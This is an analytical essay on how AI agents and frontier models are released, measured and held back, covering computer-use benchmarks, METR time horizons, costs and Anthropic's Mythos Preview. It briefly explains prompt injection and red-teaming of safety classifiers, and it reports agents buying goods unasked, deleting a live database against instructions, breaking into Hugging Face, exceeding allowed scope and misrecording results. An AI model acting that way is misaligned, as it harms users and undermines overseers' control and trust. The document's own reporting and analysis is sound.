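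This argument is more specific than the general case for releasing AI systems early and learning from their mistakes, and its prediction has come true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model the company released in September 2026 as the world's best at using computers and as having reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk under the company's own safety framework. The period in which only fairly harmless models could use computers had lasted less than two years.

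But the argument shows only that companies should start work on safety early, which they could do in private. Anthropic's staff had identified one of the main dangers, *prompt injection*, before the release. In this attack, someone hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The best case for a public release is that attackers have little reason to write such pages until agents are reading them, so a company testing in private can only guess what real attacks will look like.

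There were real stakes in October 2024 too, when Anthropic released computer use two weeks before the American elections. The company had built systems to monitor election-related activity and to steer Claude away from posting on social media or using government websites. The MIT index lists no restrictions on who could use the feature.

Anthropic advertised Claude as the first frontier model to offer computer use in a public beta, but it did not mention competition as a reason for the release. Competition may have mattered, but the release would make sense without it, because Anthropic could replace the model for all customers at once and told them to expect rapid improvement.

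### Passing the human score

The table shows how OSWorld scores rose over the next two years. The June 2026 figure comes from R&D World (2026), which took it from Anthropic's own report. The two August figures come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results.

| Date | System | Score | Version or setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original study | 12.2% | Original tasks |
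| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | Original tasks, screenshots only |
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% | Revised tasks |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1, a framework built around existing models | 60.8% | Revised tasks |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Revised tasks, run by OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | Revised tasks, run by Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Revised tasks, official results |
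| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Revised tasks, official results |

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that its new model had beaten the human score of 72.4%. Seventeen months earlier, Claude had scored about a fifth of that.

Part of the increase came from changes to the test. In July 2025 XLANG Lab finished fixing about 300 problems with it. Some websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scripts had marked correct answers wrong. Epoch AI found that the July revision had changed most of the instructions and that XLANG Lab had since changed another 10%. Fixing a task that was impossible to pass can raise scores even if the models are no better.

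Scores also depend on how a company runs the test. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model before GPT-5.4. When it let the same model see screenshots at their original resolution, the score rose to 74.0%, only one point behind GPT-5.4. Higher-resolution screenshots may also explain part of GPT-5.4's lead of nearly 28 points over the older GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.4 beat the human score by 2.6 points, or about nine tasks, but the human score is also a weak standard. It came from students who worked on the tasks before their faults were corrected, and some were probably using programs such as the image editor GIMP for the first time. Experienced users would presumably do better on the corrected version.

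OSWorld is also an imperfect test of how well a model uses a graphical interface. Epoch AI found that a model can do about 15% of the tasks using only text commands, and can avoid much of the clicking in another 30% by writing short programs. By its count, about 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the user asks to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, but a model passes even if it shrinks the page until it is unreadable. If most faulty tasks were impossible to pass, 90% would be close to the highest possible score.

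Even together, these problems could hardly explain a rise from 15% to 86%, and there are other signs that computer use became practical. The Decoder wrote that before GPT-5.4, OpenAI offered computer use only through ChatGPT's agent mode, which was unreliable and little used. One customer, whom OpenAI chose to quote, tried GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 property-tax and homeowners' association websites and found that it succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time, compared with 73–79% for earlier models. In September 2026 Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had gone from training for computer use "aspirationally" to providing real value every day (Fortune, 2026).

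### Longer tasks

A model that can reliably do two-minute tasks may still be unable to do an afternoon's work. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tested this with 108 new tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as those in the original test. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 on the original.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's instructions, finds receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and looks up missing employee details in an old report. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the agent has to ask the user a question. A second AI model answers it, using only facts the researchers gave it.

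Yuan and colleagues fixed several weaknesses of the first test. They built their own copies of 31 websites so that tasks would not break when a real site changed. Two people completed each task to make sure it was possible. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. An agent gets partial credit for the checkpoints it passes, but completes the task only if it passes all of them.

Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored about 83% on the old test, completed 20.6% of the new tasks and earned 54.8% of the partial credit. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks of under 45 minutes and none of those of more than 163 minutes.

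Mistakes were concentrated in certain tasks. If Opus 4.8 had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete a whole task less than once in ten million attempts. It actually completed one in five, so it must have failed large parts of others. The agents could usually click the right button, but they forgot conditions they had been told about, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

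Researchers wrote the new test when models had nearly mastered the old one. If researchers replace every test that models pass with a harder one, the newest scores will always look bad. But the harder tasks reflect work that people spend hours on, such as expense claims and visa applications, and an employer would care more about those than about duplicating two slides.

Scores on the new test also rose quickly. The table includes results from *OSWorld 2.0* by Snorkel AI, which helped build the test, and from a tracker run by Steel.dev. The newest results are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

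| Model | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Version or setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | First version, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | First version, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% or 44.3% | 68.3% or 77.7% | Two entries in Snorkel AI's results |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August version, with tasks and grading that Anthropic modified |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | August version, only tasks that need no internet |
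| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 79.5% | OSWorld 2.1, only tasks that need no internet |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 89.3% | OSWorld 2.1, only tasks that need no internet |

By early December 2026, the highest completion rate in Snorkel AI's results was 44.3%, more than double the best score in June. But Snorkel AI also lists a run of the same model, with the same settings, at 31.4%. The two runs may have used different versions of the test, since Steel.dev notes that the August version changed both tasks and grading. GPT-6 Astra's partial-credit score was also seven points higher on version 2.1 than on version 2.0. There has been real progress since June, but these figures are too inconsistent to measure it precisely.

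Partial credit also makes agents look more useful than they are. An expense claim with 24 of 27 details right would score about 89%, and the accounts department might still send it back.

Another early complaint was that agents were slow, but they have become faster. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the company's previous model. The person who assigned the task can do something else in the meantime.

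### Early accidents and what they taught

In the best-known accidents with early agents, both in 2025, the agent took a step with real consequences without asking first. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, bought groceries for a journalist who had only asked it to find a good price. Later that year, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to make no changes. Replit's agent worked by running commands, so clicking the wrong button didn't cause its mistake.

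When Yuan and colleagues checked for harmful side effects, they found that an agent might publish a project's code with a secret access key still in it, which would expose the account's owner. Another agent filled a computer's disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio after finding that about 398 megabytes were free.

OpenAI had meant Operator to ask before it bought anything, so its purchase of groceries without asking showed that this protection could fail in ordinary use. By March 2026, developers could set their own rules for when GPT-5.4 had to ask for confirmation. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra waits for the user's answer when a decision is important. Accidents plausibly led to these changes, but in June 2026, more than a year after Operator's purchase, agents were still guessing when they should have asked.

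OpenAI says it built a safety test in response to an accident involving Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The test checks whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond what it is allowed to do. Without the protections OpenAI adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

On another of OpenAI's tests, which used computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, the failure rate fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. A separate system that reviews the agent's actions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 4.3%, so a better model wasn't needed for much of the improvement. Anthropic's models had rates between 9.5% and 18.3%. OpenAI designed the test, on which its own model did best, and the results don't show how often agents misbehave in normal use.

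These results give some support to Anthropic's safety argument. The known accidents did limited harm, and companies had begun to fix the faults that caused them by the time they released models that could do much more damage. But the improvement came late. Almost two years after the first beta, a leading model still failed more than a fifth of OpenAI's hardest safety tasks, and its successor could already attack well-defended software.

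Agents may also cause more harm as they improve, because people will trust them with more. People who expect an agent to fail six times out of seven will watch every click or try it only on a spare machine. They may stop checking once an agent has filed fifty expense claims correctly.

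## How long AI takes to become dependable and affordable at a task

AI models usually succeed at a task some of the time before they can do it dependably. The best measurements of how long it takes to get from one to the other come from METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do.

METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

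### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, experts estimate them. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and a script marks every attempt pass or fail. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an experienced employee would probably need less time than these professionals, who are new to each project.

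METR then fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. The number *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when (*t*/*h*)^*β* equals a quarter, so the 80% horizon is *h*/4^(1/*β*). With an *h* of 100 minutes and a *β* of 0.86, the 80% horizon is 20 minutes.

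### From two horizons to a delay

Suppose a model's 50% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, is *R* times its 80% horizon, and both horizons double every *D* months. The 80% horizon then has to double log₂*R* times to reach today's 50% horizon, so the delay is *D* × log₂*R* months.

METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. If *D* is 4.3 months and *R* is 5, the 80% horizon must double 2.3 times, which takes about 10 months.

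The table applies that doubling time to five models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 uses METR's newer, larger set of tasks, and the other rows use its original set.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 min | 1.7 min | 5.5 | 11 months |
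| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 11 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.6 | 15 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 10 | 14 months |

Comparing actual releases gives similar answers without the formula. On the newer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon slightly longer than that a year later, so AI took about a year to get from 50% to 80% on one-hour tasks. It took nine months or less on tasks of three and a half hours, which was about GPT-5's 50% horizon on the newer tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, and METR published its results for that model nine months after GPT-5 came out.

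### Whether the two horizons have drifted apart

The formula assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate. METR says their trends are very similar, but the ratio in the table roughly doubles from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, because the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes. If the gap keeps widening, models will take longer to become dependable than the formula predicts.

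Some of the widening may come from the way METR fits its curve. METR found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, where the curve's predicted success rate is close to 100%. Those failures flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR's analyst changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the new results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The ratio between the two horizons dropped from 10 to less than 4.5, and the implied delay fell from 14 months to about nine.

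METR also tried giving every model the same slope, and this version was better than the usual method at predicting results not used to fit it. It implies a ratio of about 5.2 and a delay of about 10 months. Because a shared slope forces the ratio to be the same for every model, this version can't prove that the gap stayed constant, but it does suggest that METR has too little data to show that the gap widened.

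The doubling time matters at least as much as the ratio. METR estimates it at 196 days if the trend starts in 2019 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. With a ratio of 5, the delay could therefore be 7 to 15 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling times by less than 10%, though a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

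A single doubling time is also a simplification. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A delay calculated from the average trend will probably be too long for short tasks and too short for long ones.

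METR can hardly measure the 50% horizon of the newest models. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours even for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate is below 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure. The 80% horizon is easier to measure because METR has more tasks of that length, but the formula needs both horizons.

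### Whether 80% is dependable

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance, and he considers unreliability the main problem with these models. He notes that the graph for 80% success has the same general shape but much lower values.

Many employers would not consider an 80% success rate reliable either. If METR's curve held at higher success rates, a model with a ratio of 5 would need about 16 months to get from 50% to 90% on tasks of a given length, and about 33 months to get from 50% to 99%. Both figures are probably too low, since models fail easy tasks more often than the curve predicts. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

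How dependable a model has to be depends on how easily someone can check its work. Suppose a task takes a person two hours and checking the result takes ten minutes. Because the check takes about 8% as long as the task, handing the task over saves time on average if the model succeeds more than about 8% of the time. A 50% success rate would be very useful. If checking takes as long as doing the work, even a 99% success rate saves no time unless the employer is willing to skip the check.

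### Success rates on real research

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because each has clear instructions and a script that can mark the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

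These figures allow another estimate of the delay. As the success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, the odds of success nearly tripled, from 0.30 to 0.85. Going from 50% to 80% requires the odds to quadruple, from 1 to 4. At the same pace, that would take about nine months for the shorter tasks and under eight for the longer ones, close to the estimate from METR's data.

The agreement may be partly luck. OpenAI used AI to judge success, and researchers may hand over different kinds of work as agents improve. The averages also combine very different success rates. In one breakdown, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In September OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

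Agents have shorter time horizons on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam calculates that they reach 80% success on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tasks are 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap exists because experts in a field work much faster than the newcomers METR timed, but Naam argues that this accounts for a factor of ten at most. He also finds that the gap is growing, which would make the real delay longer than METR's trend implies.

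### Reliability as something separate from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues reach a gloomier conclusion than METR in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and found that reliability improved only slightly over that period while accuracy rose much faster.

Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

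Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agent's tools fail a fifth of the time. Finally, they asked the agent how confident it was in each result. Their overall score averages three qualities:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.
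- Robustness is how much of its accuracy survives when wording, formats or tools change.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.

They scored safety separately, so that good averages could not hide a rare disaster.

The calculations are meant to keep accuracy from affecting the scores. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs on a task, its score for outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². Over five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Robustness is a ratio, so an agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.9, the same as one whose accuracy drops from 40% to 36%.

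A customer would prefer the 72% agent. METR's 80% horizon rises when a model solves more tasks, whether or not it behaves more predictably, while Rabanser and colleagues largely ignore that improvement. They also penalize an agent that always succeeds but takes a different route each time, which METR does not. These differences are the main reason METR can find that 80% horizons grow quickly while Rabanser and colleagues find that reliability hardly changes.

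A model that succeeds in half of its attempts can still be consistent on most individual tasks. In METR's data, GPT-5 had a success rate of about 50% on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The way accuracy and consistency are defined can't explain everything, however, because the two can't be fully separated. An agent that averages 99% accuracy must score at least 0.96 for consistency of outcome, whereas one that averages 80% could score as little as 0.36. Newer models would have had to become more consistent if they had become nearly perfect at these tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues found that all 15 models often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models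 have more ways to attempt a task.

Scores rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their success rate more closely on average, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one setup for each, and some models could have looked more consistent in a different setup.

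METR's approach is more useful for predicting when AI will be able to do a particular task, while Rabanser and colleagues' approach is more useful to a company deciding whether to let an agent act without review. They point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a good assistant, because a person catches the failures, but may be unacceptable on its own.

### What a result costs

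Paying for repeated tries can sometimes make a model more dependable. If each try has an independent 50% chance of success, and a script can recognise a correct result, three tries raise the chance of success to 87.5%. But repetition helps only on tasks that the model sometimes gets right. On the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours given to GPT-5, no number of tries would have raised its success rate much above two-thirds.

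A first version can also perform well but be too expensive to use. In December 2024 OpenAI showed a preview of o3 that scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has estimated the cost at anywhere from about $3,000 to $30,000 a puzzle, and has more recently used $4,500. It had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

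The foundation's later results show how quickly the price fell. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at about 50 cents a puzzle, a tenth of what it had cost to have people solve one. If the $4,500 estimate is right, the price per puzzle fell by a factor of almost 9,000 in 14 months, while the score improved.

Probably few results have fallen in price that fast. OpenAI had spent extravagantly on the original demonstration, and developers had plenty of time to train models on similar puzzles. OpenAI never sold the demonstration version, which was accurate but unaffordable. The o3 that it released in April 2025 was a different, much cheaper model that users could afford, but it was less accurate, scoring about 53% at its medium setting.

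People can still be cheaper than AI on harder work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. AI is the better deal only at smaller budgets. METR applied this measure to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500.

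METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no speedup beyond random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain. Two leading contestants told METR in interviews that most of their time had gone into ideas that failed.

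Companies have not spent less on AI as results have become cheaper. OpenAI's median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 a day in October.

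## AI models held back after they worked well

Google kept its working chatbot from the general public until 2023, largely because the chatbot made mistakes that might embarrass the company. A company may also hold back a model because it is too good at something harmful. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version, saying it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, and the largest came out 264 days after the announcement (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

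Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a much better example of a model held back after it worked well than GPT-2, which wrote fluent paragraphs but soon became incoherent.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's employees began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, described a "striking leap" in hacking ability. With little human help, the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them.

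Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, cite two results from outside the company. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to carry out a simulated break-in to a computer network from start to finish. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6.

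The model also did well on tasks other than hacking. The vendor blog WaveSpeed lists its scores as 93.9% on a test of repairing real software and 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, compared with 80.8% and 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with the model as without AI.

The model still made mistakes that a good engineer would not. When one user asked it to triple-check a tutorial it had written, it found four more errors, including a function it had invented. When another asked it to speed up a program, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best.

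Mythos Preview was a strong model, but weaker models that could find software flaws, including Opus 4.6, were already on sale. The case is evidence against the idea that companies release whatever they have as soon as it works. It is hardly any evidence against the idea that first versions are poor, because Mythos Preview was not the first AI that could find software flaws.

### Who could use it

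According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, got access to the model in April, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and later gave access to about 150 more organisations.

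Anthropic said it restricted the model because the same skill helps defenders repair software and attackers break into it. Early access would give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model. The company said its formal safety policy did not require the restriction.

Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that it had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to eventually offer similar models to everyone. The company first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to try them on a less capable model. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought the risks were credible and the trade-off reasonable.

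The partners' access counts as a release because they were outsiders, and it came only six weeks after employees started using the model. Anthropic took longer to give the general public access.

### The public version

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use. It came 15 weeks after employees began using Mythos Preview and nine weeks after the partners got access. The partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, on the same day.

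The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When they detect one about hacking, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable. They also check for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. Anthropic paid outsiders to try to defeat the classifiers, and in more than 1,000 hours none of them found a method that worked on every kind of request. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards such a method in a brief test.

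Anthropic made the classifiers overcautious so that it could release the model sooner. The classifiers diverted fewer than 5% of sessions, but these included most questions about biology and chemistry, even harmless ones. The public got a strong model with rough safeguards. Korzekwa describes how makers reach a milestone by giving up other things. Anthropic's choice was similar, but it kept the model's general ability and gave up some of its usefulness to biologists.

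Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Fortune that growing confidence in the safeguards was the reason for the timing of the release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier, so it also had a commercial reason to release its best model. Computing capacity may have mattered too. Anthropic expected very high demand and intended to remove Fable 5 from subscription plans after two weeks, until it had enough capacity to restore it.

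The first general release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government barred Anthropic from giving either model to anyone who was not a US national, and the company withdrew both from all customers. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. Part of the public's wait was therefore due to the government's order rather than Anthropic's own judgement.

Anthropic continued to limit who could use the unrestricted version in later generations. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September anyone could buy Fable 5.1, but only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.1.

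Anthropic probably gave something up by waiting. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as writing in October that the delay from February to June had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei has an interest in describing the delay as a sacrifice. But if Anthropic believed it was several months ahead, the release-timing model would predict a longer wait, since a maker loses less by waiting when no rival is close.

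### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before giving the model to a limited group of users, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.

The Indian Express also reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company added safeguards. Both pauses delayed training, so they are weaker evidence than Mythos Preview that companies withhold models that already work.

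In April 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The release-timing model predicts such cuts when rivals are close. But OpenAI had strong rivals in 2026 too, so something else must have made it more cautious that year.

An accident in July 2026 may be one reason models were held back. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Commey notes that OpenAI investigated and mainly blamed a research model that only its own staff could use. The accident made releasing a badly behaved model look riskier. It also showed that a model can harm outsiders before any of them has access to it.

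### Anthropic's pause

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also moved the early training of its next model from November to January and will wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones. Amodei said that no security or safety problem had prompted the six-week training delay.

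Pausing a release and delaying training matter differently for the claim that new technologies are first released when they barely work. A pause in release widens the gap between what a company can do and what it lets the public use, but a delay in training may not, because it postpones the capability itself.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original training date or the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to end the release pause. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, so customers already had a new model. Tech Trenches still believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic mentioned a training delay in its share prospectus in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. In early December the pause was only days old, so it was too early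 to tell whether Anthropic would give up much revenue for it.

### Giving defenders a head start

Landolt and colleagues use a formal game to model releases like that of Mythos Preview. The players are an AI company, a defender who protects software, and an attacker. The company moves first and chooses how many weeks to keep its new model from the attacker. It can give the model to the defender and the attacker at the same time, give it to the defender first, or withhold it from both for the whole 48-week game.

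The defender and the attacker then race over up to three software flaws. Each can try one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. Once the program works, the attacker can use it every week, and the damage is proportional to the share of computers that still lack the patch.

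The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The company's payoff is the defender's result minus a small penalty for each action the defender takes and another penalty for each week the company keeps the model from the attacker.

A player's chance of completing a step in a given week depends on its AI model. If the chance is *κ*, the step takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that a defender with Mythos Preview has a weekly chance of 31% of finding a flaw, 31% of writing a patch and 37% of testing it. Shipping always takes one week. All four steps therefore take an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10 weeks. The table covers a single flaw and leaves out the attacker's option of studying a shipped patch.

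| Who has which model | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has a working exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

Releasing a better model to everyone speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it helps attackers more, because they have fewer steps to complete and Mythos Preview improved most at the offensive ones. Giving defenders the model first lets them finish before attackers do.

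In the full game with two flaws, the company does best by giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks before anyone else. This lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 if the company releases the model to everyone at once. The defender gains 3.48 units, where one unit is a week's damage from a completely unpatched flaw. The delay reduces the company's payoff by 0.05 a week, or 1.2 in total, so its net gain is 2.28.

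The length of the head start is much less certain than the case for having one. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks. It also gets shorter as the cost of delay rises. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that cost, so they tried a range of values. When they varied the success rates at random, some head start was best in 95% of trials for Mythos Preview and in at least 80% for each of three earlier releases.

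Even these percentages may be less certain than they appear. The success rates came from the AI model GPT-5.1, which played five imaginary security experts. Its five sets of answers may share the same errors, in which case the differences between them understate the uncertainty.

Anthropic gave its partners a nine-week head start before releasing Fable 5, which is shorter than either estimate. But Fable's classifiers were meant to keep attackers from using its hacking ability. If they work, the partners' head start in hacking continued past June. The game does not include the option of releasing a model with safeguards. It also has only one AI company, so it cannot show how competition between companies would change the best choice.

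### Whether the head start was long enough

A head start protects people only once defenders have fixed the flaws they find. Security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that by September 2026 less than 1% of the flaws found with Mythos Preview had been fixed, mostly because people still had to check and repair them. If he is right, defenders needed more time, or more help with patching, at least as much as they needed a better model.

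Commey adds that attackers may obtain a similar model elsewhere. In his model, defenders deploy their protection at a yearly rate *μ* and sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a yearly rate *λ*. The chance that a head start of *τ* years lets the defenders finish first is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ*+*λ*)*τ*)).

His illustrative values are 2.5 for *μ* and 0.95 for *λ*, so defenders take about five months on average and attackers about thirteen. With these values, a nine-week head start works about a third of the time and a 24-week one 58% of the time. Even an unlimited head start works only 72% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, no head start works more than 11% of the time.

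None of these rates comes from data, and Commey finds that different assumptions can favour a head start, permanent restriction or immediate publication. He also points out that holding back a model delays only people who cannot get an equivalent. Small organisations that were not among Anthropic's partners may have fewer alternatives than a well-funded attacker.

### A theory of quiet spells and sudden releases

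Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, explains why AI companies might alternate between long silences and sudden releases even when nobody fears misuse. In his model, a company can see how good its technology is, but customers see only occasional, noisy results. The company can make a "patch", a cheap and easily reversed improvement, or a "pivot", an expensive change that is harder to undo, such as a new underlying AI model.

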